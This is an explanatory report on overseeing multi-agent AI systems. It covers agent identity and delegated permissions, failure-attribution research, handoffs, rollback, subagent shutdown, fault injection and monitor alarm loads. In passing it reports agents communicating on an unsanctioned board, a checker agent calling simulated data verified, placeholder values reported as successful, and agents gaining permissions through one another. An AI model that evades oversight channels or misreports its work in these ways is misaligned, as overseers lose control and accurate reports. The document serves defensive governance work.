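Each running agent needs its own identity, even if it is one of several copies. If all of the pump company's subagents log in to a supplier's website as "purchasing", no one can tell from the website's records which one placed an order. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every identity to a named person who is responsible for the agent's configuration and behaviour. When one agent works for several people, the log should also show whose request the agent was carrying out.

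Identity also helps control what agents may do for one another. Suppose the stock agent has no permission to pay suppliers but asks the payment agent to send a deposit. If the payment agent treats every request from another agent as authorised, the stock agent has in effect gained permission to pay. To prevent this, the payment agent should check who originally authorised the deposit. When an orchestrator with a $10,000 limit delegates a $500 purchase, it should pass on permission to spend only $500.

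Reid and colleagues also recommend a graph that shows how information moves between agents. It should include shared files as well as messages. The pump company could use such a graph to trace the false note about the seal to every agent that had read it. A graph based only on approved connections would have shown no links between the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

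### Which agent failed, and at which step?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, human experts marked the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

The researchers then had models look for the same mistake in three ways. A model either read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the record it thought contained the mistake. At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

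Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of the same collection. The table shows the range of its results, along with those of Chen and colleagues.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
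| Zheng and colleagues, short records (about 9 steps) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long records (about 29 steps) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | 67% | 33% |

In the last row, the model could rerun the system from a suspected step and see what changed, which raised step accuracy by only three percentage points. In Chen and colleagues' results, the model also had the right answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy on full records fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step.

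The percentages for the long records imply that Zheng and colleagues used only 28 of them. A score of 36% is therefore ten correct answers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 54%. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that the step is harder to identify than the agent, for every method it compares.

A model that identifies the step that caused a failure only about a third of the time may save a company little time. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or 27 minutes each. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to check a model's suggestion and, if it is wrong, another 27 minutes to find the cause by hand. When 36% of suggestions are right, the average is about 27 minutes per failure (10 + 0.64 × 27), the same as without the model. At 50%, the model saves three or four minutes per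 failure.

Some of the models' apparent errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Wang and colleagues found a larger problem in the long records. In 25 of the 58 runs, the content-filter failures described earlier prevented any agent from writing the final answer. The answer key still attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browsed the web. A model that learned to pick the web-browsing agent could therefore score well without identifying what went wrong.

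The studies also define the cause differently. Suppose the pump company had a second agent to check the stock agent's notes, and that agent approved the false one. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the cause is the stock agent's misreading, because correcting it would have prevented the purchase. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the mistake was recoverable until the check failed. The company may need to fix both agents, so a tool that identifies only one cause can lead it to stop investigating too early. In 34 of the 95 runs they studied, Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure.

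Two other approaches may improve on asking a model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. The system then checks each step against the rules and gives the list of violations to another model. At the pump company, one rule might be that the quantity ordered matches the production plan.

Zheng and colleagues instead looked for signs of the failing step in the internal activity of small open models. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the best prompt identified the failing step in 14% of short records, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified it in 48%. The researchers conclude that the models' internal activity contains more information about the failure than their answers do. But the classifier learned from labelled failures in the same collection, so it may have partly learned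 where mistakes usually occur. A company also can't use this method on a model it can reach only through a provider's service.

### Stopping a bad handoff or a bad result

There is much less evidence about containing failures than about diagnosing them.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | Recommended, but without measured results |
| Checking the result against the original request | Judged likely to help, from records of failed runs |
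| Rollback | Judged sufficient in 35 of 95 failed runs |
| Shutdown that reaches subagents, time limits and caps | Recommended, but without measured results |
| Fault injection | Reveals weaknesses in experiments, but its effect on later failures is unknown |

A structured handoff is a form with fixed fields that one agent must complete before another accepts its work. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and ask.

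The pump company's order form could require the part, the quantity, the production plan number and the source of any claim about stock. Software can reject an incomplete form without using a language model. But an order for 4,000 motors instead of 400 would still pass, because its quantity field is filled in.

Agents may also fill a field with a useless value. In some of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent passed a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" to a tool, which then reported success. The software should check the values too, for example by confirming that the production plan exists and lists the same quantity. It also needs a limit on how often agents can send a form back to each other, or a disagreement could go on indefinitely.

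The message-tracing defence that Xie and colleagues tested is stricter because it checks what a message claims as well as whether it is complete. The results support checking the content of messages between agents, but they don't show how much a form alone would help.

A final check must compare the finished work with the user's original request, in the user's own words, because the orchestrator may have misstated the task. In ten of the 95 failed runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task. A checker that saw only the team's instructions could have approved work that followed them but didn't do what the user asked.

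Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge which controls could have caught the error in each run. It estimated that an independent checker that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, and that a clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have caught 67%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place to test the estimates. In 44 of the runs, an existing check approved something it should have rejected. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

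### Undoing work and stopping subagents

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, and a rollback restores it. According to Wang and colleagues, restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, because a rollback doesn't correct a faulty plan or rule.

Rolling back one agent may not be enough even when its plan was sound. If the pump company restores the stock agent but leaves the false note in the shared file, the agent may read its own mistake and adopt it again. The company should use the graph of who read the note to decide which agents and files to restore.

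A rollback also can't undo the effects of agents' actions outside the system, and it may cause agents to repeat those actions. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint at 10:00 and the payment agent pays a supplier at 10:05. If the company restores the checkpoint at 10:10, the agent will have no record of the payment and may send it again.

Ordinary software often prevents this by giving each request a number, so the bank can refuse a second request with the same number. But an agent writes each request anew and may give the second one a different number. The payment software should therefore take the number from the invoice, so it stays the same however the agent words the request. The 95 runs provide little evidence about such problems, because in 92 of them no action affected a shared or outside system.

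Sometimes the company needs to stop the agents altogether. If it stops only the orchestrator, the subagents may keep working unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator pass the shutdown signal to every subagent it has started. Subagents should also have a time limit, in case the orchestrator crashes before it can send the signal. A ten-minute limit stops an abandoned subagent, but it also stops useful work that takes longer unless the orchestrator renews the limit.

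A cap on subagents should apply to the whole system. If each agent may start up to three subagents, four levels of delegation can produce 120 (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). A cap of 20 for the whole task prevents this, but some large tasks will take longer.

Stopping agents in the middle of a task can also cause damage. For example, an ordering agent might have placed an order but not yet recorded it, so another agent may order the same parts the next day. Someone has to check for unfinished actions before restarting the system.

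### Breaking the system on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a failure to see how the system responds. Reid and colleagues suggest making a subagent unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result, delaying a response or having two tools return contradictory answers. Testers then observe whether the agents contain the fault, make it worse or recover from it. They should start with a few agents in an isolated environment with limited actions, then gradually make the test more realistic.

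Xie and colleagues used this technique when they planted a false notice, and Yu and colleagues used it when they switched off one agent's function. Both experiments revealed weaknesses, but neither measured whether fixing them reduced failures in later use.

Agents can respond differently to the same fault each time, so one test of each fault isn't enough. Even if the pump company's agents contain a fault in all 30 trials, their failure rate for that fault could still be 10%, because a system with that rate passes 30 trials in a row about 4% of the time. Testing 20 faults 30 times each requires 600 runs, and the company must make sure that none of the test orders reach a supplier.

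Artificial faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to find the failing step from the words and fragments of text in each record. It found the exact step in 90.9% of failures that researchers created by injecting an error, but in 27.1% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. Two rival methods found it in 73% and 77% of the injected failures, and in 11% and 19% of the natural ones.

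Other factors explain part of this drop. The program had to choose from about six steps on average for the injected failures, compared with 27 for the natural ones. It also had 6,257 injected failures to learn from and test on, but only 218 natural ones. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a diagnostic tool will work as well on natural failures as on injected ones. It should collect its own past failures and test the tool on them.

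### A million actions and 4,000 false alarms

A monitor that watches every agent can produce more alarms than people can read. Suppose a retailer's agents take a million harmless actions a day, and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reported for its automated check. The monitor raises 4,000 false alarms a day. Reading them at two minutes each takes about 133 hours, a full working day for about 17 people.

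Most of the alarms will be false. If the agents also take 100 dangerous actions a day and the monitor catches 83 of them, only one alarm in 49 is correct. Sending every alarm to reviewers would recreate the approval fatigue that the monitor was supposed to relieve.

One response is to group similar alarms. If the 4,083 alarms fall into 200 groups and a reviewer spends five minutes on each group, the work takes about 17 hours, or roughly one working day for two people. However, a real alarm can end up in a group of false ones that look the same. For example, a group of 300 alarms about payments to regular suppliers might include one payment to a changed bank account. Grouping by account number would separate it, but only if someone had anticipated that risk.

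The company can also rank the alarms and read only the most serious. One reviewer who spends two minutes on each can read 240 a day. If those include 60 of the 83 real ones, a quarter of the alarms the reviewer reads are real, which should help them stay attentive. But nobody reads the other 23 real alarms. The reviewer could check 40 of the remaining alarms at random each day to find out what the ranking misses, but would find a real one only about every four days.

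Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce the false alarms much further. If their errors were independent, both would flag only 16 of the million harmless actions (0.004 × 0.004 × 1,000,000). But both would catch only 69% of the dangerous ones (0.83 × 0.83), compared with 83% for one monitor. Monitors tend to make the same errors, so they would probably agree on more than 16 false alarms.

Software can respond to an alarm without waiting for a person. Suppose it blocks every flagged action, and each wrongly blocked action costs the retailer $5 in delays. The false alarms then cost $20,000 a day, which is worthwhile if the 83 dangerous actions would have caused more than $241 of damage each on average. Stopping a whole agent costs more, because other agents may be waiting for its work. A company could automatically hold a single suspicious payment, pause an agent after several alarms, and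 let a person decide whether to stop the whole system. Circuit breakers work on the same principle, but someone has to choose the thresholds, which Reid and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

### What a company loses when other organisations' agents join

The pump company can use all of these controls only while it governs every agent involved. Reid and colleagues therefore divide deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, agents from several organisations interact under shared rules, such as those a parts marketplace sets for its members. In the third, agents meet in an open environment with no common authority, for example when the ordering agent searches the internet for a new supplier and deals with whatever agent answers.

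| Control | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The company can record the whole chain | Each member records its own part, and the rules must provide a way to join them | The company can record only its own side |
| Identity | The company identifies every agent | Members need a shared identity system | Nobody can require every agent to have a verified identity |
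| Reversal | The company can undo its internal changes | It needs the other side's cooperation or a dispute process | It may have nobody to ask |
| Shutdown | The company can stop every agent | It can stop its own agents, and the marketplace may be able to pause others | It can stop only its own agents |
| Testing | The company can test the whole system | Members can test together if the rules provide for it | It has to guess how other agents will behave |

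A company can leave the first tier without noticing, for instance when a supplier starts using an agent to answer its emails.

Reid and colleagues use a purchase of server hardware to illustrate what changes in the second tier. A buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to reverse it.

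In this tier, organisations also need to trust one another's records. Reid and colleagues suggest that each member sign its part of a shared log in a way that reveals later changes. The signature proves who submitted an entry but not that the entry is true, so a supplier could still sign a false statement about its stock.

In an open environment, the number of participants can be uncertain. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person with many agents can make a dishonest supplier look well reviewed. Technical standards for verifying agents exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identities. There is also no established way to stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, because each operator controls only its own platform.

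The tiers are a way of working out who can act. They don't measure danger, because Reid and colleagues based them on existing research and conversations with industry and didn't compare failure rates between tiers. A careless company can do more damage with its own agents than a careful one does with agents on the open internet.

For open environments, they recommend either limiting an agent to narrow tasks or relying on voluntary standards that other agents may not follow. The standards are still immature, so the pump company would do better to limit its agent. It could let the agent look for new suppliers and collect prices, but have a person verify each new supplier before any agent can order from it.
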